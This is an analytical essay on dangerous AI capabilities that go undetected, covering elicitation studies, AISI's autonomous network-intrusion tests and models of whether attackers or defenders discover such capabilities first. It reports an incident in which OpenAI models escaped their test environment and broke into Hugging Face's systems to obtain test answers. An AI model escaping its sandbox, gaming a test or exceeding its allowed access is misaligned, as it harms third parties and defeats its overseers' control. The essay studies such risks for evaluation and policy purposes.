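The better supported of the study's two conclusions is that gpt-oss added little to what people could already do with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. This conclusion is fairly reliable because Wallace and colleagues gave extra training to their own model but not to its rivals, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

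The conclusion that gpt-oss stayed below High is less certain, because it depends on how well OpenAI imitated a determined attacker. Wallace and colleagues concede that they may have fallen short. Their training data was small and contained no real zero-days, their scaffolding was simple, and they did not put back the biological documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training. OpenAI had better staff and equipment than most attackers, but it had to finish before the release, while outsiders who have downloaded the parameters can try new methods for years. In the results from Vidoc Security and Fort, better scaffolding turned failures into successes on the same models, which suggests that this is a real weakness.

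Judging each model against its predecessors can also miss a gradual rise in capability. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach the High or Critical level without any single release looking like a large step. In 2026, AISI found that open-weight models were only about four or five months behind hosted ones on short hacking tasks.

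### AISI's hardest network

By late 2026, AISI was testing hosted models on Zero Energy, a simulated network much harder than its earlier ones. It imitates the systems of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had deliberately left a way into its earlier networks for models to find, but it left none in Zero Energy, so a model could succeed only by finding a weakness the designers had missed.

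AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both Astra models broke in without human help every time they completed a run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never broke in.

| Model | Release | Result on Zero Energy | Median successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | No success in any attempt | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | From early September 2026 | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours, $429 |
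| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November 2026 | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours, $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its networks before. AISI had spent five months on Zero Energy and expected it to last much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off OpenAI's public safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, so in effect they started with an intruder's foothold. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and notes that Sol,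 the model that failed, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

The missing security team could matter a lot. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a separate examination by the security-testing company Irregular, reports that the model scored 52 percent on tasks that involve evading detection, almost the same as Sol's 51. A model that can break in but is only moderately good at hiding might do much worse against people who are looking for it.

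Irregular's results also depended heavily on the difficulty of the test. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent and Sol 94 percent on Irregular's individual tasks in simulated network attacks, but on Zero Energy, one model succeeded in every completed run and the other in none. Irregular saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets. That doesn't contradict AISI's result, since the targets were different and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. But it became clear in December that Irregular's finding was not the limit of the model's ability.

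### Who could have known, and when

According to Constantin, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI released the model. OpenAI published its safety documentation on 17 November, according to Thesis9, and rated the model Critical for cybersecurity. AISI therefore had its results about four days before the launch, and the public learned of them two weeks after the launch. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that the launched model had tighter safeguards than the tested version, and that users who wanted broader access to its security skills faced extra vetting.

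The order was less favourable for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September. OpenAI gave the model to a limited set of organisations first and to paying ChatGPT users and software developers over the following days. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) shows that AISI had access before the public release, but that work tested whether the model would attack off-limits targets. The Zero Energy network was probably not ready in time, because AISI built its harder networks after Mythos Preview's success in April and Zero Energy took five months.

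Paying customers therefore had GPT-6 Astra for almost three months before the public learned that it could break into a hardened network on its own. Attackers did not necessarily discover this sooner, because customers had the model with its safeguards on, while AISI tested it with them off. OpenAI had also given defenders some warning by stating that it could not rule out the Critical level. But anyone who got around the safeguards in September could have learned what the model was capable of long before most of the companies it might be used to attack.

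### Whether tests foretold the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to do this, and they were trying to get the answers to the test. They escaped through a previously unknown flaw, then gained higher privileges and moved from one system to another. According to OpenAI, the model that mainly drove the attack was an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release and was running without the usual safeguards.

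In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Barry (2026) argues that the ability itself was not a surprise, because benchmarks and expert assessments had already suggested that leading models could carry out an attack of this kind. In *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, Barry adds that the attack required no jump in ability beyond what people already knew Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do.

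The published evidence mostly supports this. The benchmark of 898 repaired flaws came out two months before the breach. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120 of the flaws and its GPT-5.4 exploited 54, according to the benchmark figures quoted in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in real software. In AISI's tests that spring, both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had moved through a simulated company network in a 32-step attack.

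So tests had covered each part of the attack, but not the whole sequence against a live company. But Barry was writing after the event, when it was obvious which results mattered. In June, a security manager at Hugging Face would have had to pick those results from many others and conclude that a complete attack was possible. The tests also measured what models could do when asked, and the people running OpenAI's evaluation had not asked for the attack.

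### Threats nobody thought to test

Testers have worried about hacking and biological weapons for years. They know what an attack looks like, so they can write tasks, hire experts to set a baseline and argue about thresholds. They cannot write a task for an ability that nobody has imagined. At the time of the gpt-oss study, OpenAI's framework tracked three kinds of severe risk: biology, cybersecurity and a model's ability to improve itself. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned for the first two and left out the third because they thought the model was nowhere near the framework's High threshold. They acknowledge that gpt-oss may have had effects in areas they did not measure.

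Many researchers want to work on detecting hidden capabilities. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 topics in AI reliability and security. Of the 53 who answered, 16 rated the detection of unmeasured or latent capabilities, more than rated any other topic. On average they gave it 4.38 out of 5 for importance and 4.25 for the progress that 10 million dollars could buy over two years. One concern in the written comments was that researchers may be able to detect abilities they already suspect, but that finding unanticipated ones could be much harder. This fits the experiments with password-locked models, where the best methods needed a correct example of the hidden skill.

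The survey is weak evidence about experts in general because only about a tenth of the 515 people O'Brien and colleagues invited took part, and each rated only the topics they chose. Some respondents suggested practising on models that researchers have given a hidden ability, as Taylor and colleagues did. That is useful training, but researchers can only hide abilities they have already thought of.

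Zero Energy suggests a partial remedy. AISI did not plant a way in, so it did not have to imagine the route in advance, and the models found routes that its designers and reviewers had overlooked. Testers could use the same approach elsewhere by setting a broad harmful goal in a safe simulation and seeing how the model reaches it. They still choose the goal, so they would miss an entirely new kind of harm. The approach is also harder to use in biology, where a simulation can't confirm that a novel method would work in a laboratory.

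Developers may have little incentive to look very hard. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company may benefit from understating its model's abilities if a high score would bring stricter rules.

### What the rules require

The European Union comes closest to specifying how thoroughly developers must search for hidden capabilities. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and document adversarial testing. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Under the code's safety chapter, signatories should match the elicitation abilities that people misusing the model in a given scenario would realistically have. The methods listed include fine-tuning, scaffolding and extra computing time. Signatories should also run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour.

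This standard is right in principle because it bases the testers' effort on the attackers' effort instead of on custom. In practice, the effort required depends largely on which attackers the developer considers realistic. Imitating a lone criminal might take a few hundred dollars and a public coding tool. Imitating a capable state could take millions of dollars and months of specialist work, and the developer would have to guess at the state's secret methods.

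Developers' own frameworks leave them more discretion. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss says that testing an open-weight model should include a "reasonable range" of the ways someone could feasibly modify it, but OpenAI decides what is reasonable. OpenAI's definition of Critical also concerns what a model can do without human help, whereas real attackers can guide a model, choose an easy target and take over when it gets stuck. Calif's researchers did much of this when they exploited FreeBSD with Opus 4.6. A model that falls short of Critical on its own could therefore still be enough for a skilled team.

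## Who is likely to find it first

A developer that tests a model before release gets the first chance to find a dangerous ability in it. If the tests miss the ability, attackers and defenders can both look for it from the day of release, and who finds it first depends on how fast each side searches.

### A race between two searches

Suppose a newly released model has one dangerous ability that nobody knows about. Attackers find it at a rate of *a* per year and defenders at a rate of *d* per year (the letters now stand for rates, not days). At a rate of 0.5, a side searching alone would need two years on average. Assume that both rates stay constant and that the two searches are independent, so one side's progress has no bearing on the other's. The chance that attackers come first is then their share of the combined rate:

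*a*/(*a* + *d*).

If attackers do come first, the defenders' search simply goes on. At a constant rate, past failures bring success no closer, so defenders still need 1/*d* years on average, and this is the mean exclusive window. If defenders come first, there is no exclusive window. Averaged over both outcomes, the expected exclusive time is

*a*/(*d*(*a* + *d*)).

If *a* = 0.5 and *d* = 1, attackers come first one time in three, the mean window is a year, and the expected exclusive time is four months. Half of the windows would close within about eight months, but one in twenty would last more than three years. These values of *a* and *d* are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

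If defenders double their rate to 2, the attackers' chance falls to one fifth and the expected exclusive time to about five weeks. Halving the attackers' rate instead would give them the same chance, but the expected exclusive time would be about ten weeks, because defenders would still take a year to catch up whenever attackers found the capability first. Defenders who search faster are more likely to find it first, and they catch up sooner when they don't.

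Defenders can also start early. If they have the model for *T* years before release, the attackers' chance of coming first becomes

e^(−*dT*) × *a*/(*a* + *d*).

With the original numbers, a month of early access lowers the chance that attackers find the ability first only from 33 to 31 percent. If defenders searched intensively enough during that month to find the ability in a month on average, the chance would fall to 12 percent. Early access therefore helps little unless people and computers are ready to use it. AISI could learn a great deal from a few days with GPT-6.2 Astra because it had already built Zero Energy.

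### What sets the two rates

Nobody has measured *a* or *d*, even for ordinary software. Ozment (2007), in *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models*, divides the effort behind a discovery into the number of searchers, their skill and the hours they work. Ozment knew of no database of flaws that recorded all three. The number of users is a poor substitute, because the share of users who look for flaws differs between products and changes over time. For example, millions of people may use an AI model without any of them trying it on hospital software.

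It is hard to predict whether attackers or defenders will find a hidden capability first, but easier to say which side each factor favours. Outside users vastly outnumber a developer's testers, and most mean no harm, but they help defenders only if they recognise and report what they find. Criminals have a strong motive because a single working method can pay for the whole search. A company's testers have to work through a long list of possible harms, and the problems they find may delay a product their employer wants to sell.

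Expertise in a particular kind of harm may matter more than expertise in AI for finding a hidden capability. Someone who has spent years committing insurance fraud knows which step usually fails and would notice at once if a model got past it. A machine-learning engineer might see the same output and not realise it was significant. Developers can hire specialists in the harms they already worry about, but not in every kind of crime.

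Refusals slow down both attackers who use a hosted model and independent researchers. The developer's own staff can switch them off, and anyone with the right skills can train them out of an open-weight model. Legal risk affects the two groups more unevenly, deterring researchers more than criminals. A researcher who gets a model to help with a crime may break the provider's terms or even the law, and could lose their career, while criminals have already accepted the legal risk. Strict rules without an exception for good-faith research can therefore lower *d* more than *a*.

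### Why developers usually lead

The general case for expecting defenders to find a capability first rests on the cost of training. Pilz and colleagues note that a given level of performance gets cheaper to reach over time. Training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper training lets small developers reach levels that only large ones could afford before. But the same savings let large developers train something better still, so they usually reach each new level first. Smaller firms get there later, and individuals later still, by which time the large developers have moved further ahead.

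This argument is conceptual and its curves are not fitted to data, but it describes the most capable general-purpose models quite well. The company that trains such a model has it before anyone else, can run it without refusals, and can afford to run many copies. For these reasons, Anthropic's staff were the first to see Mythos Preview write exploits.

The argument has exceptions. A large developer loses its lead if performance reaches a ceiling, because followers then catch up. Some dangerous abilities may also come from small specialised models. Pilz and colleagues note that training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computing as training GPT-3. The basic version of the argument also assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves. After a release, attackers can search the leading developer's model, so their smaller training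 budgets no longer hold them back. The developer's only remaining advantage is what it learned before release.

### Where attackers can lead

Attackers are most likely to find a hidden capability first in fields that no tester has considered. Ozment's 2007 paper describes a similar pattern in software testing. Testers concentrate on the operations people use most and remove most of the faults there, so the remaining faults tend to be in parts that people rarely use or test. If AI testers concentrate on hacking and biology, the capabilities they miss will increasingly be in other fields.

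A few neglected fields can account for most of the danger. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that there are ten fields of harm with one hidden ability in each. Attackers search every field at a rate of 0.5 per year. Defenders search nine of them at a rate of 5 per year and the tenth at 0.1. Defenders would come first about 83 percent of the time overall. But the expected time during which only attackers have the ability would be about a week in each of the nine well-searched fields and over eight years in the tenth, or 98 percent of the total. In reality, attacks would probably reveal the ability sooner. A developer could truthfully report that it usually finds dangerous abilities first and yet leave attackers with a very long window in the one field it neglected.

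### How often two people find the same flaw

The race assumes that attackers and defenders search independently, but there are no good records of who first discovered which AI ability. The best available test comes from software flaws, where we can ask how soon someone else finds a flaw that one party has found and kept secret.

In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment examined Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Microsoft sometimes credited several people with reporting the same flaw, so Ozment used their public reports and emails to check whether they had worked separately. Of the 182 flaws with a credited finder, at least 14 had two or three independent finders.

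In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris counted duplicate reports of flaws in the records of three open-source projects, Chrome, Firefox and OpenSSL, and in Google's records for Android. They looked mostly at flaws of high or critical severity and counted a duplicate only if two different parties had reported the same flaw. An earlier version of their study had also counted duplicates generated by Google's testing software and repeat reports from the same person. After they removed these, the duplicate rates for Chrome and Firefox fell by about three percentage points.

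| Study | What counts as rediscovery | Sample | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Separate people report a flaw to Microsoft before the patch | 182 credited flaws, 2002–2004 | 7.7% |
| Herr and colleagues | Separate parties report a flaw before its fix is public | 2,679 flaws, 2009–2017 | 12.7% overall: OpenSSL 3.5%, Chrome 10.8%, Firefox 14.0%, Android 21.9% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Outsiders disclose a flaw that a private group holds | 207 exploits, 2002–2016 | About 5.7% in a year, 40% over 14 years |

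The estimates differ largely because the studies measured different things. Herr and colleagues counted overlap among people who report flaws to the same companies, often for a reward, and who may well use the same methods. Ablon and Bogart compared publicly disclosed flaws with those held by a private group that chose flaws for use in attacks. They suggest that such groups look for different flaws and use different techniques. Automatic testing, for example, often finds different flaws than a person reading code does. The studies also covered different software. About 60 percent of the private group's flaws were in closed-source products, mostly Microsoft's. Ablon and Bogart had usable dates for only about 127 of the group's flaws.

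Duplicate reports also understate rediscovery, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out, and some projects keep poor records. For example, two groups independently found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL credits only one. But some people submit the same flaw under several names to collect more rewards, which inflates the count. All three studies also leave out adversaries who find the same flaw and keep it secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that this case most worries critics of governments that keep flaws secret.

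A secret may also last less time when more people have handled it. In Ablon and Bogart's data, flaws that the group had bought from outsiders survived an average of 1.4 years, compared with 6.9 years overall. Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, gave a similar figure in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, saying that the average was closer to one year. One seller's impression is weak evidence, but it suggests that 6.9 years is too long an estimate for traded flaws.

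### Why the searches are not independent

Reports of rediscovered flaws slow down over time. In Herr and colleagues' Android data, 13.9 percent of flaws had a second finder within a month of the first report. At a constant rate, about 83 percent would have had one within a year, but only 21.9 percent did. This is partly because people stop reporting a flaw once it is patched. Some flaws are probably also much easier to find than others, so the easy ones get a second finder quickly and the hard ones rarely do.

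If an ability is hard for both sides to find, *a* and *d* may fall in proportion, which leaves the odds the same but makes the windows much longer. With *a* = 5 and *d* = 10, attackers come first a third of the time and the mean window is about five weeks. With *a* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.1, they still come first a third of the time, but the mean window is ten years. An average rediscovery rate can include both kinds of case without showing the difference between them.

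Ozment's 2005 paper lists several reasons why people find the same flaws: they use similar tools, only a small part of a program may matter for security, and new products have obvious faults that many users notice. Searchers also influence one another, since news of a new type of flaw or a new kind of target sends many people to look in the same place. Between August and October 2004, researchers published 22 flaws in software for displaying images. In the later paper, Ozment adds that programmers repeat their mistakes, so anyone who finds one has good reason to look for more like it. A statistical test on five programs, which that paper cites, found dependence for some types of flaw but not others.

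People are likely to search AI models in the same way. When a company announces that its model can write exploits, thousands of people try the same thing with whatever model they have, so the announcement raises *a* and *d* on the same day.

### Few flaws or many

In an older debate over whether looking for flaws helps defenders at all, the answer depends on how many flaws there are. Suppose a program has 50 flaws that are equally easy to find, and attackers and defenders have each found ten. There is then a 20 percent chance that the defenders have also found any given flaw the attackers know about. If the program has 5,000 flaws, the chance is 0.2 percent. Defenders who repair what they find would remove a fifth of the attackers' known flaws in the first case and almost none in the second.

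Rescorla took the pessimistic side in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). The available data could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate for years, which would suggest a practically unlimited supply. Rescorla concluded that well-meaning researchers rarely find the flaws attackers would have used, and that publishing the flaws they do find mostly shows attackers what to exploit. Rescorla also cited an earlier argument that a defender has to work much harder than a dedicated attacker to prevent a single break-in.

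Ozment answered with the Microsoft figures, which show that rediscovery is too common to ignore, and with a study of one version of OpenBSD in which people had found 39 flaws over 30 months. Two statistical models fitted the pattern and predicted that only about 4 or 11 more remained. But Ozment conceded that other models might fit without showing any decline in the rate of discovery, and later work with more data found that the decline began later and was slower. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which shows that a serious error can survive decades of searching.

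Ablon and Bogart point out that low overlap could mean flaws are plentiful, very hard to find, or both. Either way, an attacker's secret is likely to last. But if flaws are plentiful, repairing one does little to stop an attacker who can find another. Each repair matters more if flaws are few and hard to find.

### When both sides use the same AI models

AI tools have increased the number of duplicate reports. Willy Tarreau, quoted in Willison (2026), said that reports to the security mailing list for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, rose from two or three a week to five to ten a day in the two years to spring 2026. Most of the 2026 reports were correct, and different people were reporting the same bug every day, which had never happened before. In May, the founder of Linux complained of "enormous duplication" from people using the same tools, according to Slashdot's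 *Linus Torvalds*. New kernel documentation said that several researchers often found the same bug on the same day.

Similar tools probably explain only some of the duplicate reports. If the number of reports rises twentyfold, the number of pairs that could match rises about four hundredfold, so more searching would produce many more duplicates even if everyone used different tools. Same-day matches are harder to explain by volume alone and suggest that many people start looking at the same time, perhaps when a new model or tool comes out.

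A controlled test gives a better idea of how much AI searches overlap. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) took 95 flaws that their employer, AISLE, had found with its own AI system. They gave ten cheap models the relevant files without saying what was wrong, and ran each model four times on every flaw. The best model found 65. When the models also received a short security briefing, all ten found the same 21 flaws and missed the same 11.

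All ten models found 21 of the 95 flaws, and all ten missed 11. If each model's successes had fallen at random, the expected numbers would have been about 0.2 and close to zero, so the models tended to find and miss the same flaws. Of the 21 that every model found, 18 were in web applications written in JavaScript or PHP. Nine of the 11 that every model missed were in C, the language of much of the software that the internet depends on. Even so, a single run found on average only 68 percent of what the same model found in four, and one run each from the four best models found slightly more flaws than four runs of the strongest model. Two people using the same model will therefore each miss some flaws that the other finds.

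The test probably overstates how often AI tools would rediscover flaws in general, because the files were a large hint and an AI system had originally found all 95 flaws. David and Gervais (2026) found much lower rates in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, which tested six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, all in low-level software. Three models had three attempts at each flaw, again with the right file, and succeeded in only 6 of 54 attempts. Four of those successes were on the FreeBSD flaw that small models had recognised in Fort's tests. More often, the models settled early on some other suspicious piece of code.

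That result probably understates what current models can do. David and Gervais limited each stage to 15 minutes, and the identifier they list for "Claude Opus 4.7" is dated May 2025, which suggests they tested a much older model. But both studies indicate that shared AI tools make easy flaws much harder to keep secret and do less to expose difficult ones.

Separate teams have also found the same flaws in real use. Fort reports in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE and Anthropic independently found one of the flaws that OpenSSL disclosed in its April 2026 release, and that AISLE had reported it 63 days before the release. AISLE received credit for four other flaws in that release, and Anthropic for none. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also separately found weaknesses in cryptography. But AISLE was the only one to report three serious flaws it found in FreeBSD in April,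 after Anthropic had searched there. AISLE has an interest in making this comparison, and Anthropic may have had unpublished findings. Still, the three flaws suggest that even a very capable search can miss serious flaws that a later search finds.

If a new model made both sides search ten times faster than in the original numbers, attackers would still find the capability first a third of the time, but their expected exclusive time would fall from four months to about 12 days. If protecting everyone still took 60 days, most of the danger would come after defenders learned of the problem. Shared models help defenders less if attackers get the better tools first, or if the models' refusals slow researchers more than criminals.

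An AI ability is also easier to rediscover than a particular flaw. Anthropic and AISLE found different flaws in FreeBSD, but both learned that AI could find old and serious errors there. Calif and a researcher at Praetorian learned much the same from Opus 4.6 within a few months. Any of them might have kept the flaws they found secret for years, but could not have stopped the others from noticing what the models could do. A criminal group that finds an ability in a field where nobody else is looking has a much better chance of keeping it secret.

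## When exclusive knowledge is decisive

While only attackers know of a capability, defenders do not take the steps they otherwise would against it. In the invented hospital case, the software's makers do not run the criminal group's setup on their own code, so the flaws stay in place. The model's provider does not watch for or restrict customers who let the model work on one program for days. The hospitals keep their few security staff on other problems, such as fraudulent emails. When patient records disappear from one hospital, its investigators may look for a stolen password or a dishonest employee, because as far as they know, nobody can find flaws in that software so quickly.

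Keeping an AI capability secret lets attackers do harm that defenders would have prevented had they known about it. This is usually less than the total harm of the attacks. If a group uses the capability to break into hospitals, for example, backups limit the damage whether or not defenders know about the capability. Even if defenders did know, the group would break into some hospitals before anyone could repair the software. Secrecy helps attackers most when defenders have a good countermeasure and could have used it in time.

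### Whether a countermeasure can arrive in time

Suppose attackers do an amount of harm *h* each day, in a campaign that lasts at most *L* days. A countermeasure takes *R* days to put in place and then prevents a share *k* of the harm. If defenders learn of the capability on the same day as attackers, the attackers have *R* unhindered days, or *L* if the campaign ends sooner. An exclusive window of *X* days delays the countermeasure by *X* days. The extra harm that attackers can do because of the secret is then

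*k* × *h* × [min(*L*, *X* + *R*) − min(*L*, *R*)].

Say the criminal group breaks into one hospital every ten days for up to a year, with the same 120-day window and 60-day response as before. If the countermeasure works completely, the group reaches 18 hospitals instead of 6, so secrecy accounts for 12 of them. If the countermeasure stops only half of the break-ins, secrecy accounts for 6. If no countermeasure exists, or if it takes more than a year, the group would have done just as much harm if the hospitals had known from the start.

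Software flaws usually have a quick countermeasure. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch fully removes the flaw, and that many programs install updates automatically. Users may still have reasons to delay installing a patch. Bilge and Dumitras cite earlier work suggesting that more than a tenth of security patches have bugs, and say that a typical Windows user of the time had to manage 14 separate update mechanisms.

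Defences against a new pathogen can take years to develop, and for some viruses they may never come. Shevlane and Dafoe cite HIV, which still had no vaccine when they wrote. If a vaccine takes three years and an epidemic does most of its damage in the first, a vaccine started at the outbreak will come too late to prevent most of that damage, even if attackers keep nothing secret. Defenders would need a head start of about three years to have it ready at the outbreak. But secrecy can still block quicker measures. Companies that make DNA to order could refuse suspicious orders within weeks if they knew what to look for, and hospitals could test for unusual infections. The formula applies to each countermeasure separately, and in biology attackers probably gain most from secrecy by delaying the quick, partial ones.

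Physical security has similar cases. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The researcher knew of no simple or completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys, so hearing of the method helped landlords only slightly.

### Why an attacker might wait

An attacker with a secret weapon also has to decide when to use it, because using it may reveal it. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, treat this as a choice the attacker faces every year. The attacker knows the current stakes, *s*, which measure how much it would gain by using the weapon now. It also knows how often high and low stakes occur, but not when the stakes will next be high.

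Four other quantities matter. *S* is the chance that the weapon still works next year if the attacker uses it now, and *P* is the chance that it still works if the attacker waits. The discount factor *w* is what a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain today. *V* is the value of having a working weapon at the start of a year, before the stakes are known.

An attacker who strikes gets *s* now and has a chance *S* of still having the weapon next year, which is worth *s* + *wSV* in total. Waiting is worth *wPV*. The attacker should therefore strike when

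*s* > *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*.

The right-hand side is the future value that the attacker expects to lose by striking. To find *V*, let *q* be the chance that the stakes in a given year are high enough to strike, and *G* the average gain when they are. Then

*V* = *qG* / [1 − *wP* + *qw*(*P* − *S*)].

Suppose the stakes are 1 or 10 with equal chance, *w* is 0.9 and *S* is 0.3. The table compares a weapon that would probably survive a year unused with one that probably would not.

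| | *P* = 0.9 | *P* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Value if the attacker waits for stakes of 10 | 10.9 | 7.3 |
| Value if the attacker strikes whatever the stakes | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Threshold under the better policy | 5.9 | 0.7 |
| What the attacker should do | Wait for the high stakes | Strike at once |

A patient attacker has a 91 percent chance of still having the weapon when the first high-stakes year arrives if *P* is 0.9, but only about a 63 percent chance if *P* is 0.4, which is too low to justify waiting.

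An attacker whose stakes never change should strike at once. If the stakes are always *c*, the threshold is *c* × (*wP* − *wS*)/(1 − *wS*), which is less than *c* because *wP* is less than 1. Axelrod and Iliev think this describes criminals who sell stolen credit card data, and perhaps terrorists. States are different because a few crises matter far more to them than ordinary years. The criminal group in the hospital case would start work immediately, but a government that found the same capability might keep it for a war. Axelrod and Iliev therefore warn defenders against judging their own vulnerability by the attacks they see in quiet times.

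They apply the model to several real cases, including Stuxnet. It depended on four zero-days, which probably made *P* low. If each had a 90 percent chance of lasting a year, the chance of all four lasting that long would have been only 66 percent. Its designers also made it hard to notice, and it escaped detection for 17 months. A weapon that is hard to notice and has a low *P* should be used early, as Stuxnet apparently was.

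Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have waited for something more important before halting rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010. China supplied 97 percent of the world's exports of these minerals, and it cut Japan off during a dispute over a detained fishing captain. Japan released him within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so China could not use the same threat again.

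These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, because Axelrod and Iliev had no independent estimates of *S* or *P* for them. They explain China's routine cyber espionage, for example, by suggesting that *P* may have been low or *S* high. If the values can be chosen to suit each case, the model can fit almost any timing.

An AI capability also differs from the single weapon in the model because it still works after defenders repair any one flaw. It stays secret unless investigators work out how the criminal group found the flaw. While it stays secret, *S* is much closer to *P*, and the threshold is lower. If *S* rose from 0.3 to 0.8 in the example with *P* at 0.9, the threshold would drop from 5.9 to 1.9. Attackers therefore have less reason to save a capability that keeps producing new weapons than to save any one of those weapons.

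### How faster search changes the timing

Defenders who search harder for hidden flaws are more likely to find one while the attacker is still waiting, which lowers *P*. Axelrod and Iliev put *P* close to 1 for flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, because other people had rediscovered only about 3 to 5 percent of them in three years. They predicted that as more searching lowered *P*, the threshold would also fall and attackers would use their weapons sooner.

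AI tools are probably already making it harder to keep knowledge of a flaw exclusive. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer who knew only roughly what an undisclosed flaw was about. The developer's AI agents used that to find the flaw, and could have exploited it well before the public patch. If a rumour is enough, an attacker may lose exclusive knowledge of a flaw as soon as anyone else who knows of it makes a careless remark.

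In the worked example, the attacker stops waiting once *P* falls below about 0.45. Faster search therefore shortens the exclusive window but can lead to an earlier attack, perhaps in a year when defenders are less prepared. The attacker is still worse off, because the weapon's value falls from 10.9 to 7.5. If the stakes are a fair measure of the harm, defenders gain about as much as the attacker loses.

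Below that point, searching for unused weapons does not reduce their value further, because the attacker no longer keeps them unused. Defenders then have to lower *S* by noticing attacks and repairing the flaws that made them possible. If *S* fell from 0.3 to 0.1 while *P* stayed at 0.4, the value would drop to 6.5 and the attacker would go back to waiting for high stakes. Better investigation of attacks and faster search for flaws both reduce the weapon's value, but the first encourages the attacker to wait and the second encourages earlier use.

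Some real attackers seem to hurry when a secret is about to come out. Bilge and Dumitras describe the Witty worm, a malicious program released in 2004 less than 48 hours after the flaw it exploited was disclosed. The timing led to suspicions that the attacker had held back a working exploit until a patch was about to reach users. In 2011, attackers sent the file they used against the security company RSA to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw it exploited became public. Bilge and Dumitras call this evidence anecdotal.

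A leak can have the same effect. In October 2026, word of two critical flaws in the programming language PHP leaked before the fix was released. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) reports that Amazon detected attempts to exploit them on its decoy servers 12 hours before the fix and four days before disclosure. We cannot tell from the timing alone whether those attackers had known of the flaws for months or had just heard the rumour.

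### Secret attacks on a few, public attacks on many

A secret that a few attackers use may do less total harm than a public method that thousands use. The best evidence for this comes from measurements by Bilge and Dumitras. Before disclosure, attackers used 15 of the 18 flaws against fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers in the data. After disclosure, attacks rose sharply, and the number of different malicious files exploiting each flaw grew by a factor of 183 to 85,000. Of the other flaws that attackers eventually exploited, 42 percent had exploits in circulation within 30 days of disclosure.

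The public phase could do more total damage than the secret one, even if each victim loses far less. If a secret exploit costs 20 victims $5 million each, the total is $100 million. If the same flaw, once public, costs 20,000 victims $10,000 each, the total is $200 million.

AI agents speed up attacks after a flaw becomes public. Ezra and Zhang, writing for a venture capital firm, describe an investigation by the security company GreyNoise into attacks on a print-management program used by schools and offices. On the last day of August 2026, one operator set a few hundred AI agents to work on two flaws that had been public for four days. The first break-in came less than four hours later. The next morning, the agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, and GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries. The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model. The operator didn't need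 a secret flaw or a secret capability, because the victims had not yet installed the fixes.

Bilge and Dumitras's figures probably exaggerate the contrast, though. They counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure but detections by antivirus software afterwards, so many of the later attacks they counted presumably failed. Their method also missed 24 zero-days that analysts at the security company Symantec had reported for the same years, partly because the attackers had targeted only a handful of organisations. A count of infected machines can greatly understate the damage from such attacks, since stealing weapons designs or a national health register could do enormous harm while infecting very few machines.

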